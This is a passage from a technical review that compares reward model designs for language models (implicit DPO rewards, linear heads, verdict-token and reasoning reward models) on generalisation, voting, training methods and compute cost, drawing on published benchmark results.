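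With longer answers, the update compares every token of the other answer with every token of the chosen and rejected answers. Each comparison multiplies the dot product of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient. For a token a in the other answer and a token b in a training answer, the coefficient is

[1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + S,

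where S measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two places. (To compute S, multiply the two probabilities of each word in the vocabulary and add up the results.) If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive and the update resembles that of a linear head. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each word would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms are. For "Certainly" and "Yes" it is 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36. A paraphrase that shares no words with the chosen answer can therefore lose reward when the chosen answer gains it.

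### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about the one-word case. They assume that the hidden states are fixed, that every training answer is a single token, and that both designs can fit the training pairs perfectly. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The test pairs also have single-token answers, none of which occurred as an answer in training.

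Under these conditions, both models reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% at every point in training, whatever the hidden states are. The rewards of two unseen tokens, such as "Certainly" and "Never", always change by the same amount, so every test pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half right.

The linear head can do better, depending on the hidden states. The theorem compares it with the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen training answer at least 1 higher than the rejected one. After enough training, the linear head correctly ranks every test pair that this vector ranks correctly. If pretraining has put words of agreement in one region and words of disagreement in another, the linear head transfers to new words. Without this structure, the theorem gives no guarantee.

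These assumptions are far from practice, where answers have hundreds of tokens, many of them shared, and training normally changes the hidden states. The theorem shows that reliance on particular words can make an implicit reward model fail, but experiments are needed to measure how much this matters in ordinary use.

### Reworded agreement

The first such experiment used statements from a dataset that tests whether language models agree with them. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models on 80 statements, this time updating all the weights, and the chosen answer was always one that agreed. For the test, they reworded the answers, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

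Both designs were perfect on the original answers, including with 40 unseen statements. On the reworded answers, the linear head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Changing the learning rate or β made no real difference.

A score of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit reward must have learned something that made it favour the wrong answers. Negative coefficients could do this. The choice of phrases may also have contributed, because half of the disagreeing answers in training begin with "My" and so do all the reworded agreeing answers. A model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start would penalise those agreeing answers, which are the correct ones. It would still be relying on superficial words, but this overlap makes the experiment a poor guide to how much an ordinary paraphrase lowers the score.

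### Six models trained on UltraFeedback

The more realistic experiment used six instruction-tuned decoders from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds. They also trained the verdict-token design that judges one answer at a time and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

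Each test had 200 pairs. For three of the tests, GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The team checked 40 reworded answers by hand and found one whose meaning had changed. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Linear head | "Yes" token | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
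| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| Mean of the three altered sets | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| Mean of the three new domains | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |

The linear head beat the implicit reward by 10.6 points on the ordinary UltraFeedback test set, and it scored higher with every backbone and seed. Both designs fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so underfitting does not explain the gap. Razin and colleagues suggest that an ordinary test set is a mild rewording of the training set, because its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words.

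The linear head was also more accurate than the implicit reward in every comparison on the reworded answers and in most comparisons on the translations. Its average lead on these altered sets was 6.3 points, smaller than on the original test, because it lost more accuracy (8.7 points) than the implicit reward did (4.4). These results fit the idea that implicit rewards depend more on particular words, but a wider gap on the altered sets would have been stronger evidence.

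In the new domains, the implicit reward leads by almost 10 points on average. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics section, where the linear head scored close to chance. On RewardMATH, another test of mathematical answers, the two designs score about the same. The implicit reward therefore does not seem better at judging mathematics in general, and its lead on code is more consistent.

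### Training on mathematics

The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. The next table shows mean accuracy in percent on four of the tests.

| Test set | Linear head | "Yes" token | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardMATH, unseen pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

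All three designs learned RewardMATH almost perfectly. The linear head's accuracy carried over to RewardBench's mathematics section, but the implicit reward fell to chance, well below the 73.7% it reached on the same test after training on general chat. What the implicit reward learned from RewardMATH must have been tied to how those answers were worded. After training on mathematics, all three designs scored within a few points of chance on chat.

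The implicit reward was again the best on code, beating the linear head by 13.6 points. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that the buggy program in a RewardBench pair differs from the correct one in only a few tokens. An implicit reward sums a contribution from every token, so a small edit affects it directly, while a linear head's score changes only if the edit affects the final hidden state.

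### Is the classifier head the weak part?

These experiments suggest that a reward model loses little when a linear head replaces the pretrained output layer. The implicit reward keeps the whole output layer but was less accurate than the linear head on familiar data and reworded answers. The "Yes"-token model also keeps the layer, and its results resemble those of the linear head in nearly every row of both tables. It was also perfect on the reworded agreement test.

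A "Yes"-token model resembles a linear head because it also computes its reward from the hidden state after the whole answer. It always uses the probability of the same token, "Yes", so the answer's wording affects the reward mainly through that hidden state. Razin and colleagues derived the update rule for this design and found the same dependence on hidden states. The important difference is therefore between rewards computed from the hidden state after the answer and rewards computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

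Two other differences between the linear head and the implicit reward could have explained the gap. An implicit reward uses hidden states from the middle of the answer, which may be misleading, and it subtracts a reference model's log-probability. The pattern of results stayed the same when the team trained a linear head on the average of all the answer's hidden states and an implicit reward with no reference model, both on Llama 3.1 8B.

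The verdict-token models of RLHFlow and GRAM did better than linear heads on reasoning or unfamiliar data. The "Yes"-token models also use the pretrained output layer, but they read only one answer at a time and showed no such general advantage. This makes it more likely that the earlier gains came from reading two answers side by side or from the training settings. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the "Yes"-token models were trained on separate "Yes" and "No" labels and the linear heads with the Bradley-Terry loss.

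In new domains, however, the implicit reward did better. After training on UltraFeedback, the linear head scored 51.3% on RewardBench's mathematics section, while the implicit reward scored 73.7% with the same backbones and pairs. The backbones evidently contained information that separated the two answers, but the linear head, as trained, did not use it. A linear head is therefore not necessarily the safer choice for a reward model trained on general chat and then applied to code or mathematics.

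### Reward margins

Razin and colleagues also measured the reward margin, the absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair. They divided it by the standard deviation of each model's rewards to make models with different scales comparable. After training on UltraFeedback, the linear head had a larger average margin than the implicit reward on familiar pairs (1.01 versus 0.81), the altered sets (0.98 versus 0.76) and the new domains (0.81 versus 0.73). Its margin was also larger after training on RewardMATH.

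Larger margins can speed up reinforcement learning, so those of linear heads may be an advantage beyond accuracy. However, the margin does not depend on which answer has the higher reward. On RewardBench's mathematics section, the linear head trained on UltraFeedback had a margin of 1.09 but ranked the pairs barely better than chance, so the wide margin included large gaps in favor of the wrong answer.

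### Why other comparisons disagree

The earlier evidence was mixed. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both designs on Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The linear head won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, practically a tie, but over 90% on data from other sources. Razin and colleagues, in contrast, found a 10.6-point gap on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each design, while Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both and only 2,000 pairs. The gap remained when Razin's group tried other learning rates and values of β with Llama 3.1 8B, so the small dataset may be the more important difference.

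Lin and colleagues also trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The linear head was better in this test too, so the implicit reward is not always better when the subject changes.

Liu and colleagues, who created RM-Bench, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared linear-head and DPO models trained on the same preference data, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the reference. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench in percent.

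| Training data | Linear head | Implicit reward | Implicit reward, reference removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic dialogues | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward scores 2 to 5 points higher than the linear head on every dataset. RM-Bench is mostly mathematics, code and safety, while much of the training data is general conversation, so this may be another case of the implicit reward doing better in new domains. The result doesn't contradict the finding that linear heads are better on familiar data, because RM-Bench doesn't test that.

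Removing the reference model lowered performance by 6 to 14 points for Liu and colleagues but changed little for Razin and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained with a reference model and left it out only when scoring, which brings back all the differences in probability that existed before training. Razin and colleagues left it out during training as well, so the model could adapt. A developer who uses a downloaded DPO-trained model as a judge therefore needs the matching reference model. *RewardBench* (2024) also reports clear losses without it.

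Newer results mostly favour linear heads, at least outside mathematics and code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit reward from a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B scores 55.4%, while the older Skywork linear-head model from the same Llama family scores 64.7%. Their training data differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that the linear head itself is better.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports a more closely matched test. Both designs started from the same fine-tuned Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. A larger reward model provided the labels in place of people. The linear head judged answers generated by the language models more accurately than the implicit reward did, and its probabilities were closer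 to those of the labelling model.

This difference carries over to the policy when developers use a reward model to label newly generated answers for further DPO training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this training on Gemma 2B with each design as the labeller. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's answers was 13.9% with the linear head and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

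## Reward models that reason before they judge

The designs described so far compute a score or a verdict directly from the text. A reasoning reward model first writes an analysis of the answers, often several hundred tokens long, before giving its verdict. In the comparisons below, the analysis helps most with mathematics, code and pairs unlike the training data. It helps less on pairs similar to the training data, where some reasoning models perform much worse than a linear head on the same backbone. Each judgement also takes much longer, more than 200 times as long in one measurement.

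### From analysis to verdict

As with a verdict-token model, the prompt contains the conversation, two replies labelled A and B, and an instruction. Here the instruction is to compare the replies first and then give a letter in a fixed format, so that software can find the verdict. For the dinner conversation, the model might write that one guest cannot eat gluten, check the ingredients in each reply, flag the garlic bread, and end with the letter of the rice-flour reply.

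The model runs another pass through the network to generate each token of the analysis, and later passes can attend to what earlier ones produced. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly five sentences, the model can number the sentences in the response and check that there are five.

Write s for the prompt and z for an analysis. The probability of the verdict "A" is

P(A | s) = Σ P(z | s) × P(A | s, z),

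where the sum covers every analysis that the model could write. There are far too many to add up, so software samples one analysis and uses its verdict, or samples several and takes a majority vote. Voting is useless with a linear head, which gives the same reply the same score every time.

If each analysis of a pair has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, independently of the others, a majority of three analyses is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 31 is right 87% of the time. If the chance is 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 13%. Voting makes the model's more likely verdict even more likely, so it raises accuracy only if that verdict is right on most of the close pairs.

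A reasoning reward model can also score replies instead of choosing between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM this way from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model writes its own principles for judging the replies, critiques each reply, and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The same format works for one reply or for many. The team adds up the scores from several samples, so 32 samples give totals between 32 and 320 and ties become rare. They also trained a linear-head model to estimate whether an analysis is correct, and used its estimates to guide how the samples were combined.

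### Three ways to train the analysis

Preference pairs record the labeller's choice without any analysis, so developers usually have the model write the analyses itself and check which ones reach the same choice.

Supervised training keeps the correct analyses and trains the model to reproduce them. Its weakness is that correct and incorrect analyses look alike. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, give the example of a judgement that rejects the first answer for its logical errors. The same judgement may be right for one pair of answers and wrong for another. A model can lower its loss by imitating such sentences without learning when they apply.

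Preference training applies DPO to analyses instead of answers. With z⁺ for a right analysis and z⁻ for a wrong analysis of the same pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log(P(z⁺ | s) / P_ref(z⁺ | s)) − β log(P(z⁻ | s) / P_ref(z⁻ | s))).

Raising the probability of a phrase that occurs in both analyses adds about the same amount to both terms, so it hardly changes the loss. The loss falls when the steps that lead to the right verdict become more likely relative to the steps that lead to the wrong one.

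Reinforcement learning trains the reward model as a policy and rewards it for correct verdicts. Most teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of analyses for each pair, and each analysis receives a reward, for example 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight analyses are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct analysis gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes analyses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight reach the same verdict, every value is zero and the pair contributes nothing to training.

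All three methods check only the verdict. An analysis with faulty arithmetic and the right letter at the end counts as right.

Ye and colleagues compared supervised and preference training on Qwen2 7B Instruct, using private collections of human preferences about creative writing, mathematics and code. They sampled eight judgements for each pair. Since all eight sometimes agree, which leaves nothing to contrast, they also had the model write judgements to match hints, one naming the right answer as better and another naming the wrong one. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

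| Model | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Right analyses only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Right against wrong, without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Right against wrong, with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Linear head, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Linear head, both answers together | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Training on right analyses alone adds less than two points, while contrasting them with wrong ones adds as much as 21.6. The best version, Con-J, only matches the linear head in mathematics and code. Its lead is statistically significant only in creative writing, which is odd for a method that is supposed to help with reasoning. In the last two rows, reading both answers together gave the linear head no advantage, which is evidence against side-by-side reading as a general explanation for the success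 of verdict-token models.

### One backbone, the same pairs

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) compared a linear head, a verdict-token model and reasoning models, all starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models are old now, but the study is still useful because it trained every design on the same pairs. The team trained one set of models on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract, whose reasoning pairs cover mathematics, code and logic, and tested both sets on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the UltraFeedback models in the first two result columns and the UltraInteract models in the last two.

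| Design | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | UltraInteract | RewardBench reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only, with an analysis | 67.8 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Linear head | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Verdict token | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Reasoning, preference training | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

Without any training, Llama judged much more accurately when it wrote an analysis before its verdict. Its score rose from 52.3% to 67.8% on UltraFeedback and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench, though the paper elsewhere gives the last figure as 77.8%. Supervised training on correct analyses did not improve the UltraFeedback score, which was 67.4% afterward. Preference training brought the model about level with the other trained designs on familiar pairs.

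The reasoning model's lead on RewardBench came from safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without analyses scored 81.8%. It was about level with the verdict-token model in chat, hard chat and reasoning. The lead also depends on voting, because the results for models that write an analysis use the majority verdict of 32 samples. The 81.9% matches the second of three training rounds, when a single analysis scored 78.5%, slightly below the verdict-token model. After the third round, a single analysis scored 79.2%. Voting would help much less with bare verdicts, because the model computes the probability of each letter directly and 32 samples only estimate it.

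The models trained on UltraInteract differ far more. The linear head and the verdict-token model learned that dataset better than the reasoning model did, yet both did worse on RewardBench's reasoning section than Llama without any training. The reasoning model gained more than 10 points on that section. On the other sections, it scored 75.0%, a little below the untrained model's 78.0%, while the models that don't write analyses did poorly.

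A score below chance means that something made the linear head prefer wrong answers. One possible cause is RewardBench's format. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the benchmark's right answers to mathematics problems put the result in a box, while the wrong answers put it after an "# Answer" heading. A model that had learned to score boxed results lower would do worse than chance on such pairs, and a model whose analysis checks the calculation would be less affected. Nobody has tested this explanation for this linear head. If it is correct, the experiment measures resistance to misleading cues more than skill in mathematics. The same formatting difference might have affected the near-chance result of the linear heads that Razin's group trained on UltraFeedback.

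### What 32 votes add

Mahan and colleagues report results for a single analysis and for a majority vote over 32 analyses. The gain from voting depends on the training method. The figures are for the third training round.

| Training data and method | Test | One analysis | 32 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, preference training | UltraFeedback | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| UltraFeedback, preference training | RewardBench | 79.2 | 82.6 |
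| UltraInteract, preference training | UltraInteract | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| UltraInteract, preference training | RewardBench | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| UltraInteract, borrowed analyses | UltraInteract | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| UltraInteract, borrowed analyses | RewardBench | 58.2 | 58.2 |

With preference training, voting adds 1.5 to almost 5 points. It adds almost nothing for the model in the last two rows, which was trained on analyses from another source. That model's samples must nearly always agree, so it is consistently right on familiar pairs and wrong on many unfamiliar ones.

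Later reasoning models also gained unevenly from voting. A reward model that NVIDIA trained in 2025 gained about 1.3 points on RM-Bench and about 4 on JudgeBench from voting over 32 samples. GRAM-R², an 8-billion-parameter model from the same year, gained less than a point on each benchmark from 16 votes.

### Borrowed analyses

Two shortcuts are to have another model write the analyses or to reveal the right answer and ask for an explanation. Mahan and colleagues tried the second with supervised training. The resulting model did about as well as the preference-trained one on familiar pairs, scoring 73.2% on UltraFeedback and 90.8% on UltraInteract. But its RewardBench score fell with every round, from 75.8% to 69.5% for the UltraFeedback version and from 68.6% to 58.2% for the UltraInteract version.

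The team suspects a mismatch between the explanations and what the backbone would naturally write. The model learns to produce them for pairs like those in training, but on new pairs its explanations are unlike any in the training data. Another possibility is that an explanation written with the answer already known can leave out the steps needed to find it.

They also had stronger models write the first round of analyses, with the reward model writing its own in later rounds. Training on GPT-4's analyses lowered accuracy to 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6% on RewardBench, below the untrained model on both. Two more rounds on the model's own analyses raised these figures to 71.7% and 78.3%, the latter being the best RewardBench score of any supervised version. With Llama 3.1 70B as the source, the model started higher, at 70.5% and 77.1%, but its RewardBench score then fell to 63.4%. Since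 returning to its own analyses helped in only one of the two cases, the mismatch cannot fully explain the results.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *GRAM-R²*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to justify a given choice, using about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3 that come with written human feedback. For each new pair, the model wrote several justifications, and the team kept the most specific one. They measured specificity by how much a justification's log-probability rose when the pair was included in the prompt. Stock phrases gain little, so a justification that rises from −200 to −100 must be about that pair.

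Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was first trained on a million labelled pairs with these justifications. Three more rounds added 1.5 million unlabelled pairs. The reward model chose the winner of each pair, and the Qwen3 model justified the choice. The reward model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench with Qwen3's justifications in these rounds and 84.1% when it wrote its own.

The source of the analyses made a large difference in a smaller test with 100,000 pairs. The table shows the RM-Bench accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on analyses from each source.

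| Source of the analyses | RM-Bench (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on human feedback | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on human feedback | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained on human feedback | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on human feedback | 74.8 |

A small model trained to justify human choices produced more useful analyses than a much stronger model that was only prompted. Llama's analyses also helped the Llama reward model more than those from a Qwen3 model of the same size, which fits the idea that familiar wording transfers better. But analyses from larger Qwen3 models helped more than either, so the quality of the analyses can matter more than familiar wording.

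### How much of GRAM-R²'s gain comes from reasoning

With 16 votes, GRAM-R² scored 86.1% on RM-Bench, 10.1 points above a linear head's 76.0%. Without voting, the lead was 9.7 points. A verdict-token model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2%, and a version of GRAM-R² that also used the unlabelled pairs but wrote no analyses scored 80.4%. So about 3.2 of the 9.7 points come from the verdict-token design, 1.2 from the unlabelled data and 5.3 from the analyses. Those 5.3 points are not purely an effect of reasoning before the verdict, because the analyses also brought in information from HelpSteer3's human feedback.

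GRAM-R² outscored the verdict-token model by 8.7 points in mathematics, 8.1 in code and 7.6 in safety, but by only 1.2 in chat. It also scored higher on JudgeBench, 81.0% to 76.9%. The JudgeBench results are harder to trust because the plain 8-billion-parameter linear head scored 88.2% on the benchmark's knowledge questions, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.1%.

### Does the analysis support the verdict?

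A reward model's written analysis does not always agree with its verdict, so it may not provide the explanation that a bare score lacks. Ye and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rate the judgements of five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 contrasting pairs of judgements. With more training data, the analyses became more accurate but agreed less often with the verdicts that followed them.

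In one example, Con-J compared two answers to a problem about soldiers laying a 2,000-metre line. They lay 350 metres a day for three days, which leaves 950 metres, or 475 a day, for the last two. One answer gave 475, and the other gave 700 because of a subtraction error. Con-J chose the right answer, but its analysis described the wrong one as accurate and did not mention the error. Training that checks only the verdict does not penalize such an analysis, so the analysis may not show why the model preferred an answer.

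Analyses can still make training more robust. In another experiment, the team added a false cue to the better answers in part of the mathematics training data, either a particular style or repetitive padding, and then tested the models on pairs with the cue reversed. Con-J did significantly better than a version that gave only verdicts once more than about 20% of the training pairs had the style cue, or 33% had the padding. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The analyses apparently kept the model from relying on the cue but did not make it a better judge of mathematics, perhaps because the answers already included the working.

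### Reinforcement learning needs a suitable backbone

DeepSeek first tested whether explicit criteria, which it calls principles, help a model judge responses. On RewardBench's hard chat section, Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles that it wrote itself. The score rose to 68.0% when DeepSeek supplied principles from GPT-4o, keeping only those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. This filtering requires already knowing the right verdict, so it cannot be used on new pairs, but the result gave DeepSeek a reason to train the model to write better principles.

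The first training stage was supervised. The team discarded wrong analyses, along with pairs that the model always judged correctly. They also used hints, but hinted analyses sometimes skipped the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks. Partly for this reason, they added GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the best reply gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

A linear-head model that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison scored 81.7% on RewardBench. A later paper lists DeepSeek-GRM at 88.5%, though that figure may include voting. The linear-head model outscored GPT-4o on some other tests, such as PPE Preference (68.3% to 67.1%).

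Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA applied DeepSeek's method to HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of more than 40,000 human-labelled pairs. They also trained linear heads on the same pairs, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the backbone. Reinforcement learning on that backbone failed, and the team concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it responds. For reinforcement learning, they switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model trained to reason. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench, then on JudgeBench.

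| Training pairs | Linear head | Reasoning | Reasoning, 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79.9 / 73.7 | 82.8 / 73.4 | 84.1 / 77.1 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 / 69.4 | 84.2 / 72.3 | 85.5 / 76.3 |
| All | 78.5 / 68.9 | 82.7 / 75.1 | 84.0 / 78.6 |

With one sample, the reasoning model scores 2 to 4 points higher than the linear head on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench it scores up to 6 points higher, but the two are level when trained on the English pairs. Training on the English and multilingual pairs together made the linear head worse than training on either set alone, while the reasoning model handled the mixture better. The backbones differ, so some of these gains may come from the Nemotron model's earlier training in reasoning.

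The averages also hide differences between subjects. With the multilingual pairs, the reasoning model beats the linear head on RM-Bench by 9.5 points in mathematics and 7.9 in code, but loses by 9.0 in chat. The linear head also scores higher, 80.0% to 75.1%, on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and even using 32 samples does not close that gap.

### Putting the analysis inside the Bradley-Terry model

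Rewarding correct verdicts with GRPO does not fit preference data closely, because a reward of 0 or 1 does not account for the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative, BTPO, in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*.

Their model judges one answer at a time. It writes an analysis, and a further question asks whether the answer is good. The probability of "Yes", averaged over all possible analyses, is p⁺ for the chosen answer and p⁻ for the rejected one. The probability of the labeller's choice is

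P = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log p as the score. The gradient of the loss −log P is

−(p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)) × (∇ log p⁺ − ∇ log p⁻).

The first factor is the probability of the wrong ranking. It concentrates training on pairs the model gets wrong, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The team samples four analyses per answer. Suppose the analyses of the chosen answer give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.5, and those of the rejected answer average 0.25. P is then 0.67, and the first factor is 0.33. Each analysis of the chosen answer gets a weight in proportion to its "Yes" probability, so the first has a weight of 0.45 and the last 0.10. Training makes favourable analyses of the chosen answer more likely and favourable analyses of the rejected answer less likely. If the rejected answer's average were only 0.05, the first factor would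 be 0.09 and the update would be much smaller.

Feng and colleagues trained every design on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks and tested it on unseen pairs, with one analysis and no voting. The table shows accuracy in percent with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Design | Helpful and harmless | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
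| Verdict token | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning about two answers, GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning about one answer, GRPO | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning about one answer, BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The linear head beats both GRPO models on every task, and the same holds for three other backbones with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the GRPO models' failures reflect trouble with the output format rather than poor judgement, and the team counted any score below 50% as 50%. To rule out a lack of supervised training as the cause, they also tested the released 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which had both supervised training and reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0% on the three tasks, and further training on them barely helped.

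BTPO beats the linear head on every task and backbone, by as much as 9.1 points in mathematics with Qwen2.5 3B. Two further tests with Llama 3.2 3B suggest that the benefit comes from training the analyses. Without the factor for wrongly ranked pairs, BTPO's accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. Adding analyses from the untrained backbone to a linear head's input improved its accuracy by at most a point.

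Feng and colleagues blame the GRPO failures on the training objective. NVIDIA's experience suggests that the backbone was the problem, since the backbones in the failed runs were all instruction-tuned models without special training in reasoning. Mahan's team got good results from such a model, but with preference training. Reinforcement learning may require a more capable backbone because it can only reinforce good analyses that the model already writes fairly often.

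### The cost of an analysis

The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much compute a judgement needs. For two 120-token replies to the 840-token dinner conversation, a linear head processes 1,920 tokens, because it reads the conversation twice. A reasoning model reads 1,080 tokens and might write 400, for a total of 1,480. But the network can process all the tokens of existing text in parallel, while it has to generate an analysis one token at a time. NVIDIA's team estimates that a reasoning model needs more than 100 times as much compute for one judgement, and drawing 32 samples multiplies this again. The team considers such models impractical for uses like RLHF that require many fast judgements, but useful for small evaluations.

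Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, measured the trade-off within a single model. They trained Qwen3 8B to give its verdict as the first token, then used GRPO to train it to write an analysis whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. In the combined mode, the model first gives a quick verdict, then writes an analysis only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The other reflects how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average time per judgement on one A100 graphics card.

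| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token verdict | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 0.12 |
| Always an analysis | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 26.1 |
| Analysis when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, linear head | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 | – |

The analysis adds 6.6 points on average, but judging takes over 200 times as long with it. The team ran one judgement at a time. A server that runs many together would use its hardware better, so the difference in cost is probably smaller than the difference in waiting time. Skipping the analysis when the model is confident cuts the time by 27% with no loss of accuracy. On JudgeBench, where the model is seldom confident, it cuts the time by less than 10%.

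GRPO also worked well here. Qwen3 can already reason, and the first stage had taught the model to give verdicts. Skipping that stage lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's JudgeBench score from 69.4% to 55.1%, partly because the model then often failed to reach a verdict.

Writing an analysis can also turn a correct quick verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the analysis corrected a wrong quick verdict in 25.7% of cases but overturned a correct one in 18.1%. On RM-Bench, the figures were 12.0% and 4.2%. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since the analyses are randomly sampled, but a method that always chose the correct verdict when either was correct would reach 90% on JudgeBench.

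### Linear heads in the 2026 comparisons

The last row of the table is Skywork-Reward-V2, a linear-head model with the same Qwen3 8B backbone. It scores higher than the combined mode on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but 5.3 points lower on RM-Bench. However, it was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. A model that reasons may therefore need far fewer pairs, although its judgements are slower. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't include a linear head trained on the same 20,000 pairs.

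With a better backbone, the linear head scores higher than the reasoning models. The Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which Wu and colleagues leave out of their main comparison, averages 89.7 on the same three benchmarks, 5.4 points above their best model. It leads even on RM-Bench, 92.8 to 87.9. These scores and the GRPO results of Feng and colleagues make it hard to argue that reasoning reward models have superseded linear heads.

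## Scoring conversations of several turns

Most of the tests described so far involve choosing the better of two final replies. But an assistant can also fail over the course of a conversation in ways the last reply does not reveal. Its fourth reply may contradict its first, or it may forget a condition the user set at the start. It may also make a choice that looks sensible at the time but causes trouble later.

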